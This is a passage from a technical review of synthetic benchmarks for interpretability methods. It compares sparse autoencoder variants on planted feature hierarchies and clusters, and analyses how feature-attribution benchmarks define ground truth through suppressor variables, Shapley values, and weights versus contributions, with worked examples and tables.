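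That test shows that Matryoshka's lead doesn't depend on one particular depth, but it doesn't show whether the lead would remain without a hierarchy. The published variations change the number of dimensions, the correlations, the frequencies, the strengths and the depth, but none removes the hierarchy. On the independent features of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka did no better than BatchTopK. This fits the idea that Matryoshka needs a hierarchy to win, although those data differ in many other ways.

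Two choices in the SAEs' training may also have helped Matryoshka. Its groups contain the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and both the benchmark and its deeper version have exactly 128 trees, so the first group has one latent for each root. This match may be a coincidence, but varying the number of trees while keeping the groups fixed would show whether it matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also designed a new auxiliary loss to revive inactive latents within each Matryoshka group, which improved its results, especially at low L0. Matryoshka was not the only variant they adapted, since they also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for the benchmark.

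### A tree on which Matching Pursuit wins

*From Flat to Hierarchical* adapted the small tree of Bussmann and colleagues and found a different winning method. Its version has 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven are parents, and three of those have three children each. In each sample, exactly one parent is active, sometimes with one of its children, so a sample contains one or two active features, with an average of 1.36. Feature strengths average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

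Features at different levels are perpendicular, while features that share a parent overlap by an amount the designer chooses. The paper compared four SAE variants at overlaps of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9:

| Overlap | Matching Pursuit | Matryoshka | BatchTopK and ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | recovers every direction and strength | avoids absorption in some runs, but makes siblings overlap negatively | absorb parents |
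| 0.3 | recovers every direction and strength | inconsistent, and misses the overlap between siblings | absorb parents, but capture some of the overlap |
| 0.6 | recovers part of the overlap and keeps levels separate | misses the overlap | capture some of the overlap |
| 0.9 | keeps levels separate but loses the overlap | poor | poor, but capture some similarity among children |

Matching Pursuit does well when features don't overlap because, with a correct dictionary, each reading equals the true strength of its feature. Subtracting the parent then leaves exactly the child, so the greedy choices are always correct. This isn't guaranteed in SynthSAEBench, where features overlap.

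The two tests also treat sparsity differently. In the small tree, Matching Pursuit had no target L0 and kept selecting latents until it had explained almost the whole sample, whereas the other SAEs had to match an average of 1.36 active latents. Replacing two latents with one therefore had no benefit for Matching Pursuit, which removes the usual incentive for absorption. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit selected latents for a fixed number of steps.

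| | Small tree | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted directions | 20 in 20 dimensions | 16,384 in 768 dimensions |
| Active features per sample | 1 or 2 | 34 on average |
| Overlap | only between features that share a parent | slight, between all features |
| When Matching Pursuit stops | when little of the sample remains | after a fixed number of choices |
| Best recovery of directions | Matching Pursuit | Matryoshka |

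The score also suits Matching Pursuit. The paper measures how well the learned directions reproduce the planted overlap within levels and the lack of overlap between them, rather than matching directions one by one. Matching Pursuit is meant to encourage this separation between levels. But its success at low overlap doesn't depend on the choice of score, since perfect recovery would also earn a perfect MCC.

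### Concepts planted as clusters

A designer can also plant a concept as a cluster of points instead of a direction. Each sample then belongs to one cluster, and its cluster label is the planted truth. Directional scores such as MCC no longer apply, but F1 still does, because a latent either fires on the cluster's samples or doesn't.

Hindupur and colleagues analyse SAEs through their latents' receptive fields, the regions of space in which each latent fires. A latent can therefore detect a concept perfectly only if its receptive field contains all of that concept's samples and no others.

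| SAE | Shape of a receptive field | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU | the same, with a learned threshold | the same |
| TopK | a union of pyramids, where the latent's reading is among the k largest | those that differ by angle and need equal numbers of latents |
| SpaDE | a region around a learned point | those that differ by distance |

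Without offsets, doubling a sample doubles all the readings but doesn't change their order, so TopK keeps the same ones. This is why TopK separates concepts by angle more easily than by size.

#### Separability and dimension

Their first experiment placed clusters in two dimensions at different distances from the origin. A flat boundary could isolate the distant clusters but not the closer ones. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached an F1 of 1 on a distant cluster but never more than 0.5 on a closer one. For illustration, a latent that covered three clusters of equal size would have an F1 of 0.5 for any one of them, with a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. This fits their finding that the two SAEs mixed up three of the clusters. TopK did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster.

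The second experiment used five clusters in 128 dimensions that had similar total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. It reached 80% for the smallest cluster at k = 8. A k large enough for the largest cluster would give the smallest one about 120 more latents than it has dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for larger clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance for nearly all of them.

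#### SpaDE

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both problems. Each of its latents has a prototype, a learned point in the input space, and the encoder measures the squared distance from the sample to every prototype:

z = Sparsemax(−λ × squared distances)

Sparsemax subtracts one threshold from all the scores and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the activations add up to 1. In an invented example with λ = 1 and squared distances of 1, 1.5 and 4, the scores are −1, −1.5 and −4. The threshold is −1.75, so the activations are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The number of active latents depends on how many prototypes are about equally close to the input, so SpaDE can use more latents for some clusters than for others.

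SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the distant and the closer cluster. In the second experiment, with one choice of settings, the number of latents it used for each cluster nearly equalled the cluster's dimension.

These data suit SpaDE because distance to a prototype is a good way to detect clusters. A sparse sum of directions would be a much harder test, because with dozens of features active in each sample, there are far too many combinations to give each its own prototype. SpaDE's activations also always add up to 1, so their total can't show how strong the features are. Neither of the two 2026 benchmarks included SpaDE in its main comparison. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general.

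### Scoring groups of latents and subspaces

The finding that ReLU fails on surrounded clusters depends on requiring a single latent to detect each concept. Zhang and colleagues let several latents detect a concept, counting a sample as positive only if all of them fire. A single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from everything else. Several latents can enclose a surrounded concept from different sides, as long as no other samples lie inside its convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it.

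On a surrounded cluster in two dimensions, the F1 of their ReLU SAE rose from 0.405 with one latent to 0.887 with seven, and the F1 of their TopK SAE rose from 0.441 with one to 0.958 with three. They also tested 15 concepts from image and text data. ReLU did best with more than one latent for 13 of the 15, but a single TopK latent had the best overall score for 12 of the 15. Allowing groups of latents therefore helps ReLU more often than TopK, though it usually doesn't put ReLU ahead. Because a group has several chances to fit a concept, a designer who allows groups should report their size.

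The same experiments give a reason for caution when inferring hierarchies from latents. Zhang and colleagues planted partly overlapping clusters with no parents or children, yet the shape of the latents' receptive fields made the trained SAEs appear to contain a hierarchy. The regions that latents formed for inner clusters covered 92–95% of the neighbouring outer clusters, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of the neighbouring inner ones.

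Subspaces need yet another score. If a concept fills a plane evenly, no pair of axes in that plane is more correct than another. Two perpendicular latents rotated by 45° from the designer's axes span the same plane but have an MCC of only 0.71. A fairer score would be the share of each latent's squared length that lies inside the planted subspace, which is 1 for both latents. A random latent's average score would equal the subspace's share of all dimensions. In an illustrative calculation, that is about 5% for the 6-dimensional cluster of Hindupur and colleagues but 98% for the 126-dimensional one.

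### Methods tested on the structure they assume

Matryoshka, the Matching Pursuit SAE and SpaDE each came with a synthetic test whose planted structure matches the method's assumptions.

| Method | Planted structure | Assumption it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | tree designed to cause absorption | a few general features can reconstruct much of the data by themselves |
| Matching Pursuit | tree with perpendicular levels | what remains after removing one feature points to the next |
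| SpaDE | separate clusters of different dimension | samples of one concept lie close together |

Testing a method on data that matches its assumptions is legitimate, because it checks whether the method works for the reason its inventors give. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also acknowledges that Matching Pursuit may suit flat or tangled data poorly. But outperforming other methods on matching data is weak evidence that a method is better in general.

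Tests by other groups are more informative. Matryoshka won on SynthSAEBench, which its inventors did not design, but it was unreliable on a tree closely resembling their own. Matching Pursuit lost its advantage in recovering directions when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added overlap between all the features. For SpaDE, the evidence beyond artificial clusters comes from its inventors' tests on trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The transformer's activations were not designed to form clusters, so this result is better evidence for SpaDE than its perfect score on planted clusters.

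## Attribution truth as association with the target or influence on the model

A benchmark for feature attribution needs a list of the input variables that matter. One convention counts a variable as important if it is statistically associated with the target, and another if it influences the model's output. The two lists often match, but they differ on suppressor variables and on informative variables that the model ignores.

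### The two-variable suppressor

Suppose an instrument measures a disease marker s but adds a disturbance r, which a second instrument measures separately:

x₁ = s + r

x₂ = r

y = s

The target is y, and s and r are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear model subtracts one input from the other:

f = x₁ − x₂ = s

The model is always right, although x₂ is a suppressor and alone gives no information about y. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A marker may have different normal levels in men and women, even if the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level and diagnose better, but a clinician who sees that sex is "important" may wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

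If importance means association with the target, only x₁ is important. If it means influence on the model, both variables are. Simple attribution methods divide in the same way. The model's weights are (1, −1), and for a linear model the gradient is identical to the weights. The covariance pattern instead measures how each variable varies with the model's output:

Cov(x₁, f) = Cov(s + r, s) = 1

Cov(x₂, f) = Cov(r, s) = 0

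We can turn this into a ranking by adding a third variable of pure noise that the model ignores. A common score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen important variable gets a larger absolute attribution than a randomly chosen unimportant one, counting ties as half. The table shows an illustrative calculation.

| Convention | Important variables | AUROC of the weights | AUROC of the covariance pattern |
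|---|---|---|---|
| Association with the target | x₁ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Influence on the model | x₁ and x₂ | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The winner changes even though the data, the model and both sets of attributions stay the same. AUROC also may not reveal the disagreement between the two conventions, because it depends only on the order of the attributions. For example, a method that gave the three variables 0.75, 0.25 and 0 would score 1 under both.

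Keeping only the variables with the largest weights doesn't reliably remove suppressors. If the second instrument reported r/2 instead of r, the best weight on x₂ would be −2, twice the size of the weight on x₁.

### Two Shapley calculations based on R²

Shapley values depend on how one values a subset of variables. One option is R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains. If one refits the best linear model to each subset, R² is 0 with no variables, 1/2 with x₁, 0 with x₂ and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then

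φ₁ = ½(1/2 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 3/4

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1/2) = 1/4

The suppressor gets a quarter of the credit because it raises R² from 1/2 to 1 once x₁ is present. Yet Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, report a value of exactly zero for the suppressor with an R² function. They don't refit the model in that calculation. They keep the full model's weights and value a subset S as

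R²(S) = Σ wⱼrⱼ, summed over the variables j in S

where wⱼ is the weight of variable j and rⱼ is its correlation with the target, both for variables rescaled to a variance of 1. This function simply adds up separate terms, so each variable's Shapley value is its own term, wⱼrⱼ. In the example, that gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The suppressor's correlation is zero, so its weight makes no difference.

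The same paper also considers refitted models and finds a nonzero value for the suppressor, but its formula makes that value negative. This can't be right for a true R², because adding a variable never lowers the R² of a refitted least-squares model. The value is negative because the paper scales each model's weight vector to length 1. For the example above, its formula gives about −0.10 instead of 0.25.

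Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, caution that the earlier zero holds only for that example and a particular approximation of Shapley values. In linear models the zero is somewhat more general, because wⱼrⱼ vanishes for any variable that is uncorrelated with the target or has a weight of zero. The function is therefore stricter than either convention, since a variable must be both associated with the target and used by the model to receive a nonzero value.

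### A benchmark with 64 pixels

Wilming, Budding and colleagues scaled the suppressor example up to images of 8 × 8 pixels:

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η

The class label y is −1 or 1, and the signal pattern a determines which pixels carry it. The distractor ρ is a random number unrelated to the class, and the pattern d spreads it over other pixels. The last term, η, is noise correlated across pixels. The λs set the strength of each part and add up to 1.

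The signal occupies the upper left and lower left of the image, and the distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. A classifier can use the upper right to cancel the distractor in the upper left, even though the upper right contains no information about the class. The benchmark counts a pixel as important only if the signal pattern is nonzero there, so it treats any importance assigned to the right half as a false alarm.

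The group generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, λ₁ = 0.08, the classifiers were almost perfect. Besides AUROC, the group measured precision at a threshold that excludes about 90% of the unimportant pixels. This precision score doesn't penalise a method much for missing some signal pixels, since a model may not need them all.

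| Method | Result at medium and high signal strength |
|---|---|
| Covariance pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | best, and close to perfect at the highest strength |
| Correlation with the model's output | next best, but more variable |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition | moderate |
| LIME and two permutation methods | AUROC levels off at about 0.6 |
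| Anchors | poor |

The permutation methods shuffle one pixel's values across images and measure how much the predictions worsen. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network. All of these methods gave the upper right more importance than the lower left, where the signal is undisturbed.

The four best methods are closely related, so their results are not fully independent evidence. For a linear network, PatternNet is the same as the covariance pattern, and PatternAttribution multiplies that pattern by the weights. With a linear model and Gaussian data, FIRM is the covariance pattern with each variable rescaled. The covariance pattern estimates the signal pattern a, which defines the right answer. The benchmark shows that many popular methods give credit to suppressors, but its choice of ground truth largely determines the winner. If it instead defined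 a pixel's true importance as the size of its weight, the weights would win by definition.

### What it means to use a variable

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues question whether a model uses a suppressor at all. Haufe also co-authored both Wilming papers. They discuss a model like x₁ − x₂, whose output is statistically independent of x₂. Suppose s is 1 and the disturbance r rises from 2 to 3. Both instruments register the change, so the inputs go from (3, 2) to (4, 3), but the output stays at 1.

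Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already argued for distinguishing the real quantity from the number entered into the model. If only the entry for x₂ changes from 2 to 3, the inputs become (3, 3) and the output falls to 0. This doesn't contradict the first calculation, which changed the real quantity and not just the entry. An explanation of the model as a piece of software should describe the effect of changing the entry.

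That description has practical uses. If the second instrument broke and always reported 0, the model's output would be s + r. Its mean squared error would rise from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing the average. An engineer whose explanation listed only x₁ would have no warning of this. But a scientist who used the description to look for markers of the disease would waste time on x₂.

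Haufe and colleagues accept that different users need different explanations. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know everything the model uses, including suppressors. But they object that people routinely infer more from attributions, such as a link with a disease or discrimination against a protected group. A hiring model, for example, may put weight on sex only because doing so cancels an effect of sex on another input. For such inferences, they require a method to have what they call the statistical association property, which means that it gives a variable nonzero importance only if that variable is associated with the target.

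### Observational and interventional Shapley values

The same disagreement appears in how SHAP treats missing variables. To value a subset S, it averages the model's output over the variables outside S, and there are two ways to do this:

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The observational average draws the remaining variables from samples that match the known values, while the interventional average draws them from the whole dataset. For a linear model with weights wⱼ and feature means μⱼ, the interventional Shapley value of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ).

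In the suppressor example, take s = 1 and r = 2, so the inputs are (3, 2) and the output is 1. The interventional values are 3 and −2. If s and r are Gaussian, knowing only that x₁ = 3 makes the expected output 1.5, while knowing only x₂ leaves it at 0. The observational values are then

φ₁ = ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.25

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25

Taking correlations into account reduces the suppressor's value but doesn't remove it. This matches the result on the 64-pixel images, where SHAP still highlighted distractor pixels in its correlation-dependent mode. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also prove that both versions credit the suppressor in their two-variable model.

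These values also explain the two R² results, which we recover by multiplying each variable's Shapley value by the model's output and averaging over all samples. The observational values give 3/4 and 1/4, as refitting did, and the interventional values give 1 and 0, as the fixed weights did. A suppressor can therefore have a large interventional value in nearly every sample and still get zero in this average.

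Janzing and colleagues use the opposite case, an informative variable that the model ignores. Suppose the model is f = x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁, with both equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, the observational values are 1/4 for each variable, although changing x₂ never affects the output. The interventional values are 1/2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

The table adds a variable that matters only in combination with another. The target is the product of two independent variables, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the model computes that product.

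| Variable | Associated with the target by itself | Influences the model | Observational value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | no | yes | nonzero | nonzero |
| Unused copy | yes | no | nonzero | zero |
| One factor of a product | no | yes | nonzero | nonzero |

Interventional values agree with the influence convention in all three cases. Observational values agree with the association convention only for the unused copy, so they aren't a reliable test of association. A benchmark designer could plant all three kinds of variable and report the results for each kind separately, which would show what a method measures without declaring either convention correct.

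#### Experiments on each side

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the application. For a bank's loan model, they set each applicant's variables to their averages one at a time, starting with the variable that had the largest Shapley value. Using interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than using observational ones. This result was guaranteed because the model's log-odds are linear, so setting a variable to its average changes them by exactly that variable's interventional Shapley value.

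For a biological question, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. More of the 40 genes ranked near the top by observational values than by interventional values.

That result depended partly on the type of model. When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, interventional values also found more of the planted genes. The experiment doesn't test suppressors either, because its target is a sum of the 40 planted genes, and no other gene can improve a model that already uses them correctly. Its ground truth is also narrower than association with the target, since a gene that is only correlated with one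 of the 40 counts as wrong.

Janzing and colleagues tested linear models with three and ten Gaussian variables, giving some variables a weight of zero. They defined the correct attribution as wⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is the interventional value itself. Interventional estimates could therefore be wrong only through sampling error, and their errors were much smaller than those of observational estimates. The test is circular in the same way as the 64-pixel benchmark, but uses the opposite convention.

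Interventional averages can evaluate a model on impossible inputs, a weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the loan example, the model might have to score an applicant with a combination of values that no real person has. Its output for that applicant may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

### The choice made in a 2026 framework

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe both conventions and choose influence on the model. They define the importance of part j as the change in the output when they remove or alter it:

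gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

Their image task uses silhouettes of artificial birds, and removing a part might mean deleting the wings. The training data include birds with missing parts, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. This answers the objection about impossible inputs, at least for these images. A second task turns the birds' outlines into time series.

This convention lets a designer test explanations of a bad model. The time-series classifier had an F1 of only 0.63, but gⱼ still describes what it does. Under the association convention, an accurate description of that model could count as wrong.

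The third task has three input variables, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. All three contribute unequally to the label, and "removing" a variable means lowering it by one step. The score, similarity, sums the overlap between the true and estimated shares of importance and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Similarity on the three-variable task |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
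| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

The gradient wins because the truth is defined as the change in output over one small step, which is almost exactly the gradient times the step size. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP instead measure the effect of moving all the way from a baseline of zero. A designer who chooses influence over association must therefore also choose the size of the change to define the truth.

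The choice of score also affects how methods rank. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity of six methods (0.293) but the highest score on a variant of AUROC (0.932). Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME worked on image segments that separate the bird from the background, so it found the bird but not the parts that mattered.

None of the three tasks plants a suppressor, so the framework adopts the influence convention without testing it on the case where the two sides disagree. In the three-variable task, every input is in the rule and available to the model, so the two conventions would normally list the same variables.

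### Later work from Haufe's group

Some later work tries to extend the covariance pattern beyond linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, which corrects local linear explanations by relating each variable to the output separately. Haufe and colleagues report that such extensions improve performance on nonlinear benchmarks and satisfy the association property under stated conditions.

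Whitening is another possible correction, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether it reduces the effect of suppressors. To illustrate with the two-variable example, ZCA whitening turns x₁ and x₂ into (2s + r)/√5 and (2r − s)/√5, and the best weights become 0.89 and −0.45. The weights now match the covariance pattern, since each equals its variable's covariance with the target. But the second variable is no longer a pure suppressor, because whitening has mixed some of the signal into it.

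Martin and Haufe address a more basic problem, which is that looking at variables one at a time misses combinations. They illustrate this with the product of two random variables that are 0 or 1. As printed, the example fails, because the product can be 1 only when each variable is 1, so each is associated with it. The example works with values of −1 and 1, as in the table above, because neither variable alone predicts the product. A strict association rule would then call both unimportant, even though together they determine the product.

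The proposed alternative, cc-Shapley, measures how much information a variable gives about the target after an intervention fixes the other variables. In the paper's example, a patient eats before a blood glucose test. Diabetes and breakfast both raise glucose, so if glucose is high, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make breakfast look protective against diabetes. If an intervention sets the glucose value instead, that value no longer carries information about either cause, and cc-Shapley gives breakfast a value of zero.

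If x₂ causes x₁ in the earlier example, cc-Shapley gives the inputs (3, 2) values of 1.25 and 0. It credits x₁ with the benefit of removing the disturbance. These values don't add up to the model's output of 1, whereas ordinary Shapley values do when the average output is 0. The method also needs the causal relations between the variables, which researchers rarely know. It fits new models for every subset, so it explains how the variables relate to the target, not what one particular trained model does.

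Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found attributions that fit neither convention well. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions, with watermarks on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each class, or on no images. The networks in the first condition clearly relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the class.

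Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark about equally in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance they assigned to that area, but whether watermarks had indicated the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to visually striking parts of an image.

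That is strong evidence that these methods don't measure association, but weaker evidence that they don't measure influence. A watermark can change a network's output even if no training image had one, and the AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test images had one. A designer could test influence directly by removing the watermark from each image and comparing the change in the network's output with the importance each method gave to the watermarked area.

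## Attribution truth as a weight or a contribution

A designer who defines importance as influence on the model must still choose how to measure that influence. Even in a linear model, whose workings are fully known, a variable can have several correct importance scores. The two main ones are its weight in the formula and its contribution to a particular prediction.

### One model, several true scores

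Take the invented model f = 3x₁ + x₂, on data where the two variables average 2 and 1. One sample has the values 2.1 and 3, which are 0.1 and 2 above average. By weight, the first variable matters three times as much as the second. Its contribution to this prediction, however, is much smaller:

contribution of variable j = wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ)

The contributions are 0.3 and 2. They add up to 2.3, the difference between the output for this sample (9.3) and the output for an average one (7).

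| Method | What it computes for a linear model | Result | Top variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | wⱼ | 3, 1 | first |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) | 0.3, 2 | second |
| Interventional SHAP | wⱼ(xⱼ − meanⱼ) | 0.3, 2 | second |
| Input-times-gradient | wⱼxⱼ | 6.3, 3 | first |

As in the suppressor example, the gradient equals the weights and the interventional SHAP values are contributions from the mean. Integrated gradients agrees with SHAP because a linear model's gradient is constant along the path, so the method simply multiplies it by the distance from the mean. The designer's definition of the truth therefore determines the result before any experiment is run. If the truth is the weight, the gradient is perfect and SHAP identifies the wrong variable, and if the truth is the contribution, the result reverses.

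The two truths disagree on only some samples. In an illustrative calculation, the top variable would differ between them in about 20% of samples if both variables in this model were independent and normal with equal spread.

Weights also depend on units. Recording the first variable in units a tenth as large would multiply its values by ten and cut its weight from 3 to 0.3, below the second variable's weight, but its contribution would still be 0.3.

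### Baseline, sign, normalisation and cut-off

A contribution is always relative to a baseline. The table's last row uses zero instead of the mean as the baseline, and that change alone makes the first variable rank highest again. Zero is a natural baseline when it means something is absent, such as a word in a text. It makes less sense for a person's age or blood pressure.

The sign of a weight shows which way the output moves when the variable rises, while the sign of a contribution shows whether this sample's value raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline. If the second variable were 2 below its mean, its weight would still be +1 but its contribution would be −2. Ranking contributions by signed value would then put it last, and ranking them by absolute value would put it first.

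Many benchmarks divide the absolute scores by their sum, which turns the weights into shares of 75% and 25% and the contributions into 13% and 87%. This makes methods with different scales comparable, but it hides errors in sign and overall size.

A top-k score counts how many of the k most important variables a method finds. In the example, k = 1 separates the two truths completely, while k = 2 gives every method a perfect score.

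The choice of similarity measure can also change which explanation scores best. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) illustrates this with two explanations, but on the printed numbers all three of its measures favour the same one. In a different invented example that does show a reversal, the truth is (1, 0.9, 0.1), explanation A gives (0.9, 1, 0.1) and explanation B gives (3, 2, 1). A is closer by Euclidean distance (0.14 to 2.45) and by cosine similarity (0.99 to 0.97), but B has the higher rank correlation (1 to 0.5) because it has the order right.

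### OpenXAI and the weights of a logistic regression

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) use weights as the truth in *OpenXAI*. They train logistic regression models on one artificial and seven real datasets and compare each explanation with the model's coefficients. One of their scores, feature agreement, is the share of the top k variables that the explanation and the coefficients have in common, averaged over all values of k. The table gives results for HELOC, a 23-variable dataset of home-equity credit applications.

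| Method | Rank correlation | Feature agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.291 | 0.205 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.149 |

The perfect scores follow from algebra. If p is the probability that a logistic regression assigns, its gradient for variable j is

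p(1 − p)wⱼ

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every variable, so the gradient always ranks variables exactly as the coefficients do.

Integrated gradients ties for first place, although it normally returns contributions, because a setting listed in the paper's appendix turns off the final multiplication by the input. The method then returns an average gradient, which is again proportional to the weights. With the multiplication on and a baseline of zero, it would rank the variables exactly as input-times-gradient does, and its rank correlation would drop from 1 to 0.291, placing it near the bottom.

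The benchmark also has a score that needs no ground truth. It adds a little random noise to the variables that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Gradients beat SHAP on this score as well, 0.076 to 0.045 on HELOC. This result isn't independent support for gradients, because noise of equal size moves the log-odds of a logistic regression in proportion to the weights, whatever the sample's values are. If the test had reset each variable to its mean, the change would have depended on contributions.

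#### Criticism of the weight truth

Akhavan Rahnama objects that the coefficients are the same for every sample, so they describe the model as a whole, whereas SHAP and LIME are meant to explain individual predictions. He prefers the separate terms of the log-odds, wⱼxⱼ. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) had already applied this approach to logistic regression and naive Bayes.

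The objection is fair to SHAP, which was not designed to match weights. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the method, defines its scores as effects whose sum approximates the model's output, a property weights don't have. But the proposed replacement implicitly uses a baseline of zero. In the two-variable example it gives 6.3 and 3, so SHAP's scores of 0.3 and 2 would still count as wrong. Centring the variables first would remove this conflict.

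The weight convention has also spread to other benchmarks. In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) propose a score that shifts each sample against its attribution vector, retrains the model and counts misclassified samples. They validate it by checking its agreement with OpenXAI. On HELOC, its correlation with OpenXAI's feature agreement is +0.95, compared with −0.63 for ROAR, an older test that replaces the top-ranked variables with a fixed value before retraining.

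Park and colleagues take the negative correlation as a sign that ROAR may be unreliable. It may instead arise because the two tests favour different kinds of attribution. For a linear model, a shift of a given length changes the output most when it points along the weights, so GOAR favours gradients. ROAR replaces a variable with a fixed value, and the effect depends on the variable's current value, which makes it closer to a contribution.

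### XAI-Bench and Shapley values

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite convention. Its library, XAI-Bench, generates data from a known distribution, so a trained model's Shapley values can be calculated instead of estimated from limited data. One of its scores, GT-Shapley, is the correlation between a method's attributions and these values. For a linear model with independent variables, the ground truth for a feature is therefore its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its mean.

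Agarwal and colleagues cite an argument that models trained on such data may not follow the planted rule. That would be a serious problem if the ground truth came from the rule, but GT-Shapley's values come from the trained model.

XAI-Bench also reports infidelity, for which lower is better. To compute it, the benchmark changes the inputs by Δ and compares the resulting change in output with the attributions multiplied by Δ. For a linear model the output changes by Σ wⱼΔⱼ, so using the weights as attributions gives an infidelity of exactly zero, while using the contributions generally doesn't. XAI-Bench therefore has one score based on contributions and another that favours weights. The table shows both scores for a small neural network trained on nonlinear data with correlated variables.

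| Method | GT-Shapley (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.019 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.114 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.025 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.126 |

SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated variables, wins on GT-Shapley. This is almost guaranteed, because the benchmark's default ground truth is the kind of Shapley value that SHAPR estimates. MAPLE wins on infidelity. It fits a linear model around each sample, so its scores are probably slopes, which would explain why the winner changes.

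L2X, a method that selects informative variables, ranks second on infidelity although its correlation with the Shapley values is about zero. Its scores are small positive numbers that add up to 1, and infidelity depends on size, so it penalizes small errors less than large ones. GT-Shapley is a correlation, so the size of the scores doesn't affect it.

The reversal didn't occur when Liu and colleagues explained a decision tree on simulated wine data, where SHAPR led on both scores. The argument about slopes is also weaker for a decision tree, because its output changes in jumps.

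The printed formula for a third score, faithfulness, mishandles sign. It correlates each variable's signed attribution with the absolute change in output when that variable is averaged out. If a linear model's true contributions are (2, −2, 0), the absolute changes are (2, 2, 0), and the correct attributions score zero. The experiments can't have used this formula, because most methods scored above 0.9 on linear data with independent variables. That data is symmetric, so correct contributions would score about zero on average under the printed formula. The code presumably compares either two signed quantities or two absolute ones.

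### AGOP-IxG and absolute contributions

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, introduces an attribution method together with a benchmark for it. The linear task has 20 variables, of which five determine which of three classes a sample belongs to. The truth is each variable's absolute contribution to the score of the sample's class c, divided by the total:

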